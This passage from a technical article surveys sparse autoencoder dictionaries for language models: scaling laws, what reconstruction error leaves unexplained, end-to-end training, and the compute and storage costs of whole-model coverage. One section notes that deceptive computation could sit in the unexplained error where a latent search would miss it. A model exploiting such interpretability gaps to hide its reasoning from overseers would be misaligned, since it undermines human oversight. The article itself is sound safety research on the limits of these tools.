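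However, the two curves are similar over the sizes that both groups measured. In the longest Llama runs, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents reduced the unexplained variance from 0.347 to 0.280, a drop of 19%. The GPT-4 law predicts a 17% drop over the same range. The curves diverge only at much larger sizes. At 16 million latents, the Llama law is almost at its floor, while the GPT-4 law is still 0.10 above its own. Both laws could be right, since the models differ. But over such a narrow range, it is hard to tell whether the error is falling quickly toward a high floor or slowly toward a low one.

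*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the assumed floor affects the exponent. The researchers analyzed 844 public SAEs from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind collection that covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so they fitted a power law without one. At three layers of the 2B model with more sizes, they fitted the data both ways. With 50 active latents, the exponents were 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and 0.38 to 0.40 with one.

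This makes the apparent agreement between the Gemma and GPT-4 exponents less convincing. The Gemma exponents came within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 when measured five-sixths of the way through the models, the depth OpenAI used for GPT-4. But the Gemma exponents assume no floor, and the GPT-4 exponent comes from a law that includes one. The largest Gemma dictionaries also received less training relative to their size, so some of their remaining error may be due to stopping too early.

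The exponents also differed between layers, starting high near the input, falling in the middle of the model and rising again toward five-sixths of the way through. Zaher and colleagues related this to intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary in a small neighborhood. To separate its effect from that of curvature, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets. Among the sets with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error, and curvature alone for 9%. A law fitted at one layer may therefore poorly predict the error at another layer of the same model.

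### What happens when the target model grows

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With k fixed at 32, larger target models needed more latents to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less.

The large model's lower exponent could matter more than its higher starting error. If the exponent is 0.20 for a small model and 0.16 for a large one, and the floors are ignored, halving the error takes 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 76 times as many for the large one. Each halving therefore multiplies the ratio of the large model's dictionary size to the small model's by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, that ratio would be the same at every target error.

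These exponents are only illustrative, because the paper gives none for individual models. It also doesn't report how many models the researchers compared. The plot covers target models trained with from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to the full amount, and dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. All the models belong to one family, and the test used one relative depth and one sparsity. The result shows the direction of the effect but gives no formula for how many latents a model ten times larger would need.

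A smaller comparison from 2026 had a similar result. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents near the middle of three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, using the same number of training tokens for each. The SAEs explained 0.796 of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the unexplained share was about a quarter higher in the larger model (0.257 compared with 0.204).

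In the Llama experiments, quadrupling the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 latents raised the explained variance by just under 4 percentage points. If Qwen dictionaries improve at a similar rate, the 8B model would need more than four times as many latents to close the 5.3-point gap. This estimate is rough, and extra latents might never close the gap if the larger model has a higher minimum error.

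Koriagin and colleagues designed the Qwen runs to test how much SAE training data can be reused, so they did not repeat the runs with different seeds or vary the dictionary size. The choice of layer could also explain part of the difference. Across three layers of one Llama model, the explained variance ranged from 0.681 to 0.713, a spread more than half the size of the Qwen gap.

Comparisons between models can also be misleading if their SAEs differ in sparsity. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) describes three ready-made SAEs, one each for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The SAE for Gemma, the largest model, had the best reconstruction, but the share of its latents active at a time was more than a hundred times higher than in the Pythia SAE. The paper attributes the better reconstruction to this difference.

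A few unusually large activations can distort the comparison too. They contribute so much variance that an SAE that reconstructs them well can get a good overall score while doing worse on ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates that, for one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained variance was 0.245 over all tokens but 0.305 over content tokens alone. In relative terms, that difference is about as large as the one between the two Qwen models. At layers 6 and 22, counting only content tokens changed the result by only about 4% to 6%. Both Gao and colleagues and Koriagin and colleagues scaled all activations to the same length before training, which should limit this problem in their results.

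The Gemma results do not clearly show that larger models have worse exponents. When Zaher and colleagues plotted the exponents against the geometry of the activations, the layers of the 2B and 9B models followed the same trend. This suggests that the geometry of a layer's activations matters more than the number of parameters, although these two models are much closer in size than the smallest and largest that OpenAI compared. The OpenAI and Gemma results would be compatible if activations in much larger models have a higher intrinsic dimension, but Zaher and colleagues did not test this.

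Keeping k fixed may also put larger models at a disadvantage. If a larger model represents more features at once, 32 active latents will leave out more of them, however large the dictionary is. Researchers could allow more active latents for larger models, which might reduce or remove the need for a larger dictionary. Each token would then take longer to interpret, so part of the work would move from building the dictionary to reading it.

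### Perfect reconstruction without an explanation

A lower error is useful only if the latents that produce it mean something. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it would have a latent for every possible direction.

A larger dictionary can have a far lower error, and still use only one latent per activation, without explaining anything. In the earlier color example, three latents for red, green and blue, with one active at a time, lost about 3.6% of the sample activation. If 360 latents replace them, one for each degree of the circle, some latent always points within half a degree of the activation, and using that one alone loses less than 0.01%. But none of the 360 latents corresponds to red, green or blue. The latent at 97 degrees only shows that the activation points at about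 97 degrees, which an analyst could have read from the activation itself.

A larger dictionary reduces the error much faster on GPT-2's activations than on random noise. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional noise, which has no features to find, and the error fell as a power of the number of latents with an exponent of only 0.04. The exponent was about 0.26 for GPT-2's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. At these rates, halving the reducible error would take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and more than 30 million times as many for the noise. SAEs must therefore be using some structure in GPT-2's activations, although this doesn't show that each latent matches a feature.

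The error curve also cannot show whether new latents represent new features or represent old ones more finely. In the mathematical model by Michaud and colleagues, the error follows a power law in both cases, so GPT-4's exponent of 0.163 would be compatible with either.

### Which quality measures improved

Error alone is not enough to judge a dictionary, so Gao and colleagues tested theirs in four other ways. Most of these tests used GPT-2, and larger dictionaries generally did better on all four.

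The first test replaces the target model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. At a fixed sparsity, larger dictionaries did less damage, and the damage fell steadily as the reconstruction error fell. Even so, with reconstructions from the dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. A more common score compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, and the same dictionary scored 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues consider that score misleading because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

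Another test checks for features that researchers expect to find. It measures how well the best single latent performs each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a language or the sentiment of a review. Larger dictionaries usually had better latents for these tasks. The test takes little compute, but it depends on the researchers' assumptions about which features are natural.

To test whether latents are easy to explain, the team used an automatic method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. A good description must cover the cases in which the latent activates without including many others. For example, one latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" would include all the right cases, but also many wrong ones. On average, latents in larger dictionaries were easier to describe. The researchers then replaced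 every latent with the activation that its description predicted. In the best case, GPT-2 still predicted text better than a simple model that looks only at the previous token, but the descriptions preserved only a small part of what the original dictionary had captured.

The last test removes one latent at a time and counts how many of the model's possible next tokens this noticeably affects. A latent with a narrow effect should be easier to interpret than one that slightly affects every token. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the vocabulary, compared with 60% for a single dimension of the residual stream.

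Activating more latents always reduces the error in the GPT-4 law, but it had mixed results on other measures. It improved scores on the known-feature test and narrowed the effects of individual latents, but made the latents harder to describe with token patterns. With 512 active latents, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's stream, the test scores fell and the effects broadened again.

Changing the training data can also reduce the error while making the features worse. When Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries on more varied activations, the error fell and then leveled off. But feature absorption increased in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, meaning that more of the general latents failed to activate on some inputs they should have covered because a specific latent activated instead.

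The improvements on GPT-2 may not carry over fully to larger models. Gao and colleagues found that most latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. In their GPT-4 dictionaries, many latents activated on passages with no clear common meaning. They thought better methods, more latents and more training might fix this, but they had not shown that it would.

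## What is in the part that dictionaries leave unexplained?

Unexplained variance measures how much of an activation is missing from its reconstruction, but not whether the model needed the missing part. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions, the model scored 98.2% on a conventional measure, but performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

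Both figures start from the same quantity, which is the rise in GPT-4's prediction loss. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The conventional score compares this rise with the one that results from setting the activations to zero:

score = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 12.0 when zeros replace its activations and to 2.18 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces them. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18 out of a possible 10, so it scores 98.2%. The compute measure instead converts the same rise into an equivalent reduction in training compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered it by about 8%, this rise would be equivalent to training with about a tenth of the compute.

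The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it is an average over all text. GPT-4 with reconstructed activations may not have the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The damage could be spread evenly across skills or fall mostly on a few rare ones.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

The part that dictionaries leave out seems to be more than irrelevant noise. In 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 with random changes of the same size, and found that the SAE errors altered the model's predictions several times as much. This suggested that the errors were systematic and unusually damaging.

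Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but disputed the comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 responds less to a change in a purely random direction. They therefore moved each activation along the difference between two others, using either real activations or artificial ones with a realistic pattern of variation. These changes did about as much harm as the SAE errors. The harm was nearly the same at layer 6, where they ran most of their experiments, but the match varied considerably between layers.

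SAE errors in GPT-2 are therefore probably not unusually harmful for their size, but they do lie in directions that affect the model's output. Real activations also seem to have structure that a list of latents does not capture. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that small changes to a real activation barely affect the output, but that this is not true of artificial activations built from SAE latents.

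### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate the possible sources of the error. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, then tested it on another 97,000. They called the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

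For example, suppose activations have three dimensions with one feature along each, and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. It rebuilds the activation (2, 1, 3) as (2, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 3). The error is always the third coordinate, so a linear map from the activation predicts it perfectly. Features that the dictionary hasn't learned should therefore show up mainly as linear error, provided their directions are nearly perpendicular to the learned ones. Now suppose the encoder overestimates the first latent, but only when the second is also active. No linear map can fully predict that error, because it depends on a combination of latents.

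Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, with lower shares for larger dictionaries. As dictionaries grew at fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error at the middle layers of both Gemma models stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activation's variance, so nearly all the reduction in error came from the linear part. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although fewer dictionaries were available for comparison.

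Engels and colleagues also extended the trends for the 9B model to larger dictionaries. The total error leveled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too. They proposed that the whole error has three components:

SAE error = features not yet learned + dense part + mistakes introduced by the SAE

The dense part is anything, such as noise, that is spread over too many directions for a few latents to represent. In their view, the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. Only the error from unlearned features shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the dense part and the SAE's mistakes would make up the floor in the scaling laws.

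To check this interpretation, they needed activations whose features they already knew, so they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real ones. They hid some of the latents and added noise either to the input, to imitate a dense part, or to the output, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimate of each component closely followed the matching noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, and barely responded to the other. But the method did not work on artificial activations made from random vectors, so the interpretation depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents.

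Direct comparisons of the two parts found smaller differences. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part at a layer of Gemma 2 9B where the two were about equal in size. As expected, the SAE for the nonlinear part explained less of the variance (41%, compared with 46% for the linear part), and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. But explaining 41% still means that the nonlinear part has considerable structure. That structure could come from features the original SAE didn't learn, or from the original SAE's mistakes, since these are made up of its latents' directions.

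Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore accounts for a real share of the damage to predictions. But if the SAE introduced that error, this share comes from inserting a faulty reconstruction and does not show that the dictionary lacks something the model represents.

A poor choice of active latents does not seem to be the main cause of the error. When the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents on each token, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

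### Curved shapes and flat pieces

*The Geometric Wall* offers another explanation for the remaining error, based on the shape the activations form. Approximating a circle of radius 1 with straight segments shows the basic idea. With six segments, the circle bulges out by 0.13 at the middle of each one. With 12 segments the gap is 0.034, and with 24 it is 0.009. Each doubling makes the gap about four times smaller, but no finite number of segments reduces it to zero.

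For segments of a given length, the gap grows with curvature. Segments 0.5 long leave a gap of about 0.03 on a circle of radius 1, about 0.07 on a circle of radius 0.5, and none on a straight line. Extra pieces shrink the gap more slowly when the shape has more dimensions. Halving the width of the pieces takes twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a surface and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional shape.

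A few active latents can cover a flat piece of activation space, much as a segment covers part of the circle. The comparison is inexact because two active latents can rebuild every point of an actual circle, which lies in a flat plane. A gap is unavoidable only when a shape bends through more dimensions than there are active latents.

Zaher and colleagues tested the idea on their 150 artificial data sets, which had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Intrinsic dimension better predicted how quickly the error fell, but curvature better predicted how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Among the sets with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the remaining error, and intrinsic dimension alone for 23%.

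Thirteen of the sets were completely flat, and the SAEs reconstructed them almost perfectly, as one would expect, since 32 active latents are more than enough to cover 16 flat dimensions. This result also makes it unlikely that a general training failure caused the error on the curved sets.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because only three layers in each of the two Gemma models had dictionaries in enough sizes to fit a floor. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Three layers would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and this would happen in both models one time in 36. Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in Gemma, so these layers cannot show which of them matters.

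A comparison across all layers gives stronger support for a link with geometry in general. Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of neighboring layers and predicted how quickly larger dictionaries would reduce the error in those layers. Predictions based on curvature and intrinsic dimension were more accurate than any based only on a layer's position in the model.

The "geometric wall" that Zaher and colleagues describe is an error that falls only slowly over the dictionary sizes that researchers can train. They do not claim that the error would remain in an unlimited dictionary, and none of this shows that it would. Enough segments can approximate a circle to any accuracy.

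### What a larger dictionary would change

There are four main explanations for what dictionaries leave unexplained, and each may be correct for some of it. They differ in what researchers would gain from a larger dictionary.

| Source of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | The error keeps falling and the new latents represent new concepts | Training text in which those concepts are more common |
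| Curved features | The error falls slowly, and many new latents divide known features more finely | Dictionaries whose entries can represent curved shapes |
| Noise or other dense structure | Almost none | More active latents per token |
| Mistakes by the SAE | Little or none | A different training objective or SAE design |

Features that the dictionary has not learned certainly account for some of the error, since even the largest Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for many London boroughs. They probably don't account for all of it, because the nonlinear error at Gemma's middle layers did not shrink as dictionaries grew.

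The explanation based on dense structure has a mathematical basis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when the latents are perpendicular and only k can be active, they capture at most about k log d / d of variation spread evenly over d dimensions. With 32 active latents and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 6.5%. The proof does not cover dictionaries with more latents than dimensions, but the experiment on pure noise by Gao and colleagues suggests that these also improve very slowly. Gao and colleagues mention noise as a possible reason for the floor in their GPT-4 law. If so, at least some of that noise must affect the model's predictions, because both parts of the error did in Gemma.

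Curved features are harder to identify from the error alone, because they could contribute to either its linear or its nonlinear part. Michaud and colleagues found few near-duplicate latents in Gemma dictionaries, which is some evidence that curved features don't play a large role.

### Training for predictions instead of reconstruction

An ordinary SAE uses its capacity to reduce squared error, even in parts of the activations that the model hardly uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's output into GPT-2 during training and instead penalized differences between the resulting predictions and the original ones. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed, and a sparsity penalty still limited the number of active latents.

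At the same sparsity, these end-to-end SAEs increased the prediction loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones. Braun and colleagues then compared three SAEs that did similar damage to the predictions:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
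| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An analyst would have at most about half as many latents to read per token. Ordinary SAEs could not match this through scale alone. Neither enlarging their dictionaries from about 46,000 to 77,000 latents nor doubling the training data made a noticeable difference.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. More seriously, the first version, which trained SAEs only on predictions, produced very different activations in later layers. GPT-2 might therefore have reached the same answers through a computation that the original model does not perform, and the latents would then explain that computation instead. The version in the last row of the table also penalizes differences in later activations. In the last few layers, its errors were about as small as those of an ordinary SAE, and it kept most of the benefit of end-to-end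 training.

Better predictions do not guarantee that individual latents matter more to the model. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along single latent directions, end-to-end latents did not affect the output more than ordinary ones. At similar sparsity, the latents trained only on predictions had the smallest effect.

Much of the benefit can also be achieved with less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs normally and added the prediction objective only for the last 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss. Small adjustments to the target model or to the SAE's output had similar effects, but combining the methods added little. Karvonen concluded that they probably all correct the same simple error.

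If that is right, part of the damage in substitution tests has little to do with missing concepts, and the 10% figure for GPT-4 may exaggerate how much of the model's knowledge the dictionary lacks. Nobody has reported the same correction for that dictionary, though. The short additional training had mixed effects on other tests. For one type of SAE, single latents became better at detecting known concepts, but the SAE became less useful for removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier.

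An SAE can explain less variance than another and still preserve the model's behavior better. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only what remains of an activation after a linear prediction is subtracted. On Pythia 1.4B, they explained less variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

### How a small error can hide an important computation

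For safety work, the share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor guide to the share of behavior it leaves unexplained. A dictionary that misses 20% of the variance might miss almost nothing that affects a particular decision, or it might miss the step that determines the decision.

Suppose a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations is active on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the activation's variance on those tokens. Leaving it out of the dictionary would increase the unexplained share of variance by about one part in 20 million. Even if the prediction loss on those tokens rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. Neither measure would reveal the gap, because both average over all tokens.

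The missing part can also contain steps of ordinary computations. The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where it must agree with "girls". The researchers kept the SAE latents but replaced the errors at the last token with their average values in all but the last two layers. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the performance with every component averaged, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 latents in layer 18 or 19 raised it to roughly 0.8.

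One interpretation is that the errors in earlier layers carry information that the model uses to compute those later latents. Rarity probably does not explain the gap, since verb agreement is very common in ordinary text. But the results are preliminary and cover one task, and replacing so many errors at once may have disrupted the model in other ways. The researchers also could not rule out that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn.

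A search of the latents for signs of deception could find nothing while the relevant computation takes place in the error. Researchers can test for this without knowing what the error contains, by removing it and checking whether the behavior under study changes. If the behavior stays the same, the latents are probably enough to produce it. If it changes, either the dictionary has missed something or removing the error has disturbed the model.

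Analysts may also be able to predict where a large dictionary will be least reliable before it is trained. On Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Analysts could therefore use a small dictionary to find passages that need closer checking, although this would show only where the error is large, not where it matters.

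## How much compute does it take to build the dictionaries?

Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts and usually reconstruct activations more accurately. Training compute grows faster than dictionary size because each additional latent adds work on every token and a larger dictionary needs more tokens.

### The cost of one training run

An SAE consists almost entirely of two matrices. If activations have d numbers and the dictionary has n latents, the encoder and the decoder each have n × d weights. To score the latents for one activation, the encoder performs n × d multiplications and about as many additions, or 2nd operations. A decoder that processes every latent takes another 2nd. Training also has to work backward through both matrices to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as long as the forward calculation. Training on T tokens therefore takes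 about

12 × n × d × T operations.

This is six operations per weight per token, the same rule of thumb developers use for language models. It slightly overstates the compute needed to train an SAE. One of the six matrix multiplications in a normal training step calculates how the input should change, which is unnecessary for an SAE because its input is a fixed activation.

Most of the remaining arithmetic involves zeros. If 32 latents are active, the decoder uses only those 32 directions, and only their weights need an update. Programs called sparse kernels can skip the rest, but they can't skip the encoder's forward calculation, because the SAE has to score every latent to find the strongest ones. That leaves about 2ndT operations, a sixth of the dense total. Training time may fall by less, because processors handle large dense multiplications more efficiently than scattered lookups.

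Running the target model to produce the activations adds about two operations per parameter per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a stream 8,192 numbers wide, this equals the compute needed for dense training of a dictionary with about 1.4 million latents. Running the model takes most of the compute if the dictionary is much smaller than that, but adds about 9% to the dictionary's training compute at 16 million latents.

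### A budget for a billion latents

OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. It has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, but if the width were 8,192, the formula would give about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

A billion latents, which might be enough for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, would be about 62 times as many. The compute required then depends on how much more training data the larger dictionary needs. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, n, roughly as n<sup>0.65</sup> for GPT-4 and n<sup>0.6</sup> for GPT-2. At the GPT-4 rate, a billion latents would need about 15 times as many tokens, or 590 billion.

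Gao and colleagues warn that this trend must eventually end, because each latent would receive less and less training signal. Under the frequency rule from the Sonnet experiments, the rarest concept to get its own latent in a dictionary of 16 million appears about once in 16 million tokens, or 2,500 times in 40 billion. With a billion latents, the rarest such concept would appear only about 590 times in 590 billion tokens. To keep 2,500 examples of it, the number of training tokens would have to grow in direct proportion to n, reaching 2.5 trillion.

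The table gives the dense training cost for each case, for one layer and for a model with 80 layers.

| Latents per layer | Training tokens | Operations for one layer | Operations for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 40 billion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 billion, tokens growing as n<sup>0.65</sup> | 590 billion | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 1 billion, tokens growing as n | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

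Templeton and colleagues also found that as the compute budget grew, the ideal number of latents rose a little faster than the ideal number of training steps, so data needs grew somewhat more slowly than dictionary size. They noted that this might change at higher budgets. On the other hand, the figures in all three rows may be too low for a fully trained dictionary, because OpenAI's run stopped before convergence.

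The dictionaries would also be very large. A single-layer dictionary with 16 million latents of this width has 260 billion weights, nearly four times as many as the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. One with a billion latents has 16 trillion weights.

For comparison, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most", the largest Claude models may have used more.

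If an 80-layer model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, training a dictionary of 16 million latents for every layer would take about 5% as much compute as training the model. A single dictionary with a billion latents would take between 0.6 and 2.5 times as much compute as the model, and one of that size for every layer would take between 46 and 200 times as much.

### When the dictionaries cost more than the model

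In 2024, Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all of Sonnet's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They wrote that this "won't be tenable" and called for far more efficient algorithms.

The worked budget supports this judgment if a full account needs a billion latents per layer, but the judgment could be wrong if it needs fewer. The answer depends on the number of features, which is unknown. With 10<sup>26</sup> operations for 80 layers, developers could train dictionaries of roughly 70 to 100 million latents each, or 175 to 290 million if sparse kernels delivered their full sixfold saving. That is several times the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary.

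The comparison with 10<sup>26</sup> operations may also understate the dictionaries' relative compute. Anthropic does not publish the width or depth of its models, and a wider model would increase the dictionaries' compute proportionally. An ordinary model with eighty layers of width 8,192 has about 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training the dictionaries of 16 million latents would already take about 80% as many.

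A simple ratio shows what drives this. Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12d² weights, so training it on D tokens takes about 72d²D operations. Dividing the cost of the layer's dictionary by this gives

dictionary cost / model cost = (n / 6d) × (T / D).

The number of layers cancels out, so covering a deeper model with dictionaries takes no more compute relative to training the model. That ratio rises when the dictionary grows faster than the stream's width, or when its training data grows faster than the model's. In the example, the dictionary has almost 2,000 latents for every dimension of the stream. Training it is feasible only because it uses a small fraction of the tokens that the model was trained on.

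A full account may not require a dictionary for every layer. Each layer adds to the same stream, so a concept that appears at one layer often persists at the next. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined dictionaries from several layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. Simply joining the dictionaries produced many latents that represented roughly the same concept, so the researchers went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely matched ones they had already chosen. If most latents repeat in this way, multiplying the compute for one layer by 80 greatly overstates the compute needed.

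### What Google DeepMind spent

Google DeepMind has built two public collections of dictionaries that cover whole models. Their costs are a useful check on the calculation.

For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also covered three layers of the 27B model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents between them, many of which probably overlap. The number of SAEs rises to more than 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are included.

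Building Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second figure excludes the compute used to generate the larger model's outputs that the 9B model learned from. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which puts Gemma Scope at 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> or more. The whole collection therefore took about as much compute as the estimate for OpenAI's single dictionary of 16 million latents. The Gemma streams are narrower than the 8,192 numbers assumed in that estimate, and each Gemma SAE trained on only 4 to 16 billion tokens.

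Each SAE took little compute to train. With a dictionary of 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day.

Storing the activations was harder. Each activation takes four bytes per dimension, so 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in all. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once. Stored activations are especially useful to researchers who train many SAEs on the same layer, for example to compare levels of sparsity. The disks also have to be fast, because training just one SAE on the 9B model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

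Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers more models and stores much more data.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Latents per dictionary at every layer | about 16,000 to 131,000 | about 16,000 and 256,000 |
| Largest dictionaries | about 1 million latents, at three layers of each fully covered model | about 1 million latents, at four layers of each model |
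| Data stored | about 20 pebibytes | about 110 petabytes |
| Weights trained | hundreds of billions | more than 1 trillion |

The figures for storage and weights in the second collection come from Google DeepMind (2025). If each of those weights had been trained on 8 billion tokens, as most were in the first collection, dense training would have taken about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This estimate is rough because the collection also includes dictionaries that span several layers, for which McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels. With these kernels, the compute for such a dictionary grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than with its square.

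Between the two releases, Google DeepMind extended full coverage from a 9-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one, but the largest dictionaries stayed at about a million latents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained dictionaries of about 16 million and 34 million latents in 2024, each for a single layer. Covering every layer at those sizes would be a much bigger project. In the worked example, storing 40 billion activations would take 1.3 petabytes per layer and about 105 petabytes for 80 layers, nearly as much as all the data stored for Gemma Scope 2. With a billion latents and 590 billion tokens per layer, the total would be about 1,500 petabytes.

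### Getting more from the same compute

Preventing dead latents is the simplest way to save compute, because a dense training run uses as much compute on a dead latent as on a live one. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, Anthropic trained nearly three latents for each live one. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the latents died, and at that rate ten must be trained for each live one. With their fixes, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary are dead. It has about 2.6 times as many live latents as the Sonnet dictionary would at the same size, although the two also differed in other ways. Reviving the remaining 7% would add only about 8% to the number of live latents, so little further saving is possible here.

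Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute that remains after using sparse kernels. Gao et al. and Templeton et al. both suggested them as a way to build much larger dictionaries. A Switch SAE that divides its latents into 32 equal groups, for example, scores only one group for each activation.

The measured saving on GPT-2 was smaller, about tenfold at the same error. If the same saving held in the worked example, covering 80 layers with a billion latents each would still take 5 to 20 times as much compute as a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That estimate is optimistic, because a Switch SAE needs more latents than an ordinary one to reach the same error. If the extra latents are duplicates, a billion latents in a Switch SAE would cover fewer distinct concepts than a billion in an ordinary one, and analysts would have to read the duplicates too.

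Developers can also reuse a dictionary when they fine-tune a model. A company may turn one base model into many products, and training a new SAE for each would repeat most of the work. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's SAEs and continued training on conversations in which Gemma had written the replies. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most latents remain useful after fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the existing SAEs made training converge faster, but they don't give the compute saved. Similarly, they started training dictionaries that span several layers from single-layer ones.

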